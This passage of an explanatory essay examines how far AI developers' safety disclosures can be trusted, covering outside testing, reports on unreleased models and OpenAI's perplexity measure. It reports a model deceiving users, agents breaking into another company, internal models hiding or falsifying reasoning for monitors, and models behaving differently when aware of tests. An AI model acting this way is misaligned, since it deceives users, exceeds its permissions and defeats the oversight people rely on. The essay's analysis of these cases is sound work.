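Developers can reply that their precautions are expensive. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, and OpenAI accepted a large increase in computing costs. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because scarcity can raise a product's price, and a company short of computing power may be glad to have fewer customers. A better reply is that some of their disclosures are unflattering. OpenAI gained nothing obvious from announcing that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived its users or that its agents had broken into another company.

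Outside testing is the most convincing reply to the suspicion that a developer's claims are publicity. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, to assess its risks in cyber, loss of control, weapons and harmful manipulation. AISI then published results showing that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated network attack. AISI does not profit from sales of the model and tested rivals in the same way, so publicity can't explain that result. But testers depend on companies for access, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish about them.

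### What developers disclose about unreleased models

Outside tests mostly cover models that a company is about to release or has released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies had far more powerful models they were struggling to make safe enough to release. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to keep future models for internal use only or stop training new ones. They also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

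Her sources are anonymous, and people who want training to stop have a reason to describe the models as frightening. Her two dozen sources may also have heard the same stories from one another, so their reports may not all be independent. But neither company denied that it had stronger models. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

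Some of the evidence is public. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, after working with an unreleased research version of Claude. She adds that OpenAI used an unreleased model of its own to help write proofs for hundreds of problems.

Two days before her article, OpenAI published a measurement of its unreleased models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should report how well their models predict text. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

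A model reads text in tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, in a text it didn't see in training. A perfect predictor would score 0. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a score of L means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was e^−L.

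Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the following abilities that OpenAI associates with these scores. The figure for the unreleased model comes from *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
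| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Transformative skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.732 | 48% | An unreleased model |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The last row is an unusually frank forecast. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki wrote of these abilities that "we may not be testing for them today". Nobody can score this forecast properly because it doesn't specify any ability. Evaluators can still use it to judge roughly when to search more widely, since the unreleased model is already close to that range.

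The measure would have given little warning of some past surprises. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. The progress between them came almost entirely from further training and from models that reason at length, and perplexity doesn't capture either. Pachocki says that the mathematical results began once OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76. But everything else about the models was improving at the same time, so the lower score may not have caused the results. Even if it did, no one had predicted which ability would appear at which score. Ganguli and colleagues had found the same with GPT-3, whose average error fell smoothly while its skill at addition jumped.

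Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each splits text into tokens in its own way. If one company's tokens are longer, so that the same text contains 10% fewer of them, its model will score about 0.89 instead of 0.80 even if it predicts the text equally well. That difference is unrelated to ability, yet slightly bigger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed its method of splitting text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and thezvi is unsure whether OpenAI's graph corrects for this. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate.

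Microsoft made its result comparable with OpenAI's by using the same test text and splitting it the same way. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which Microsoft puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies report bits per byte in future, which measures prediction per byte of text and so doesn't depend on tokens.

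Pachocki also wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He expects current methods of checking a model's aims to work less well as models become more aware that they are being tested. PYMNTS notes that he proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

Anthropic had not published comparable figures by the end of November. thezvi called on it to do so, but thinks securities law may prevent the company from publishing them for now. Anthropic was in the quiet period that follows a sale of shares, due to last until 14 December, and if it published a number, it could face lawsuits over why its prospectus had left that number out.
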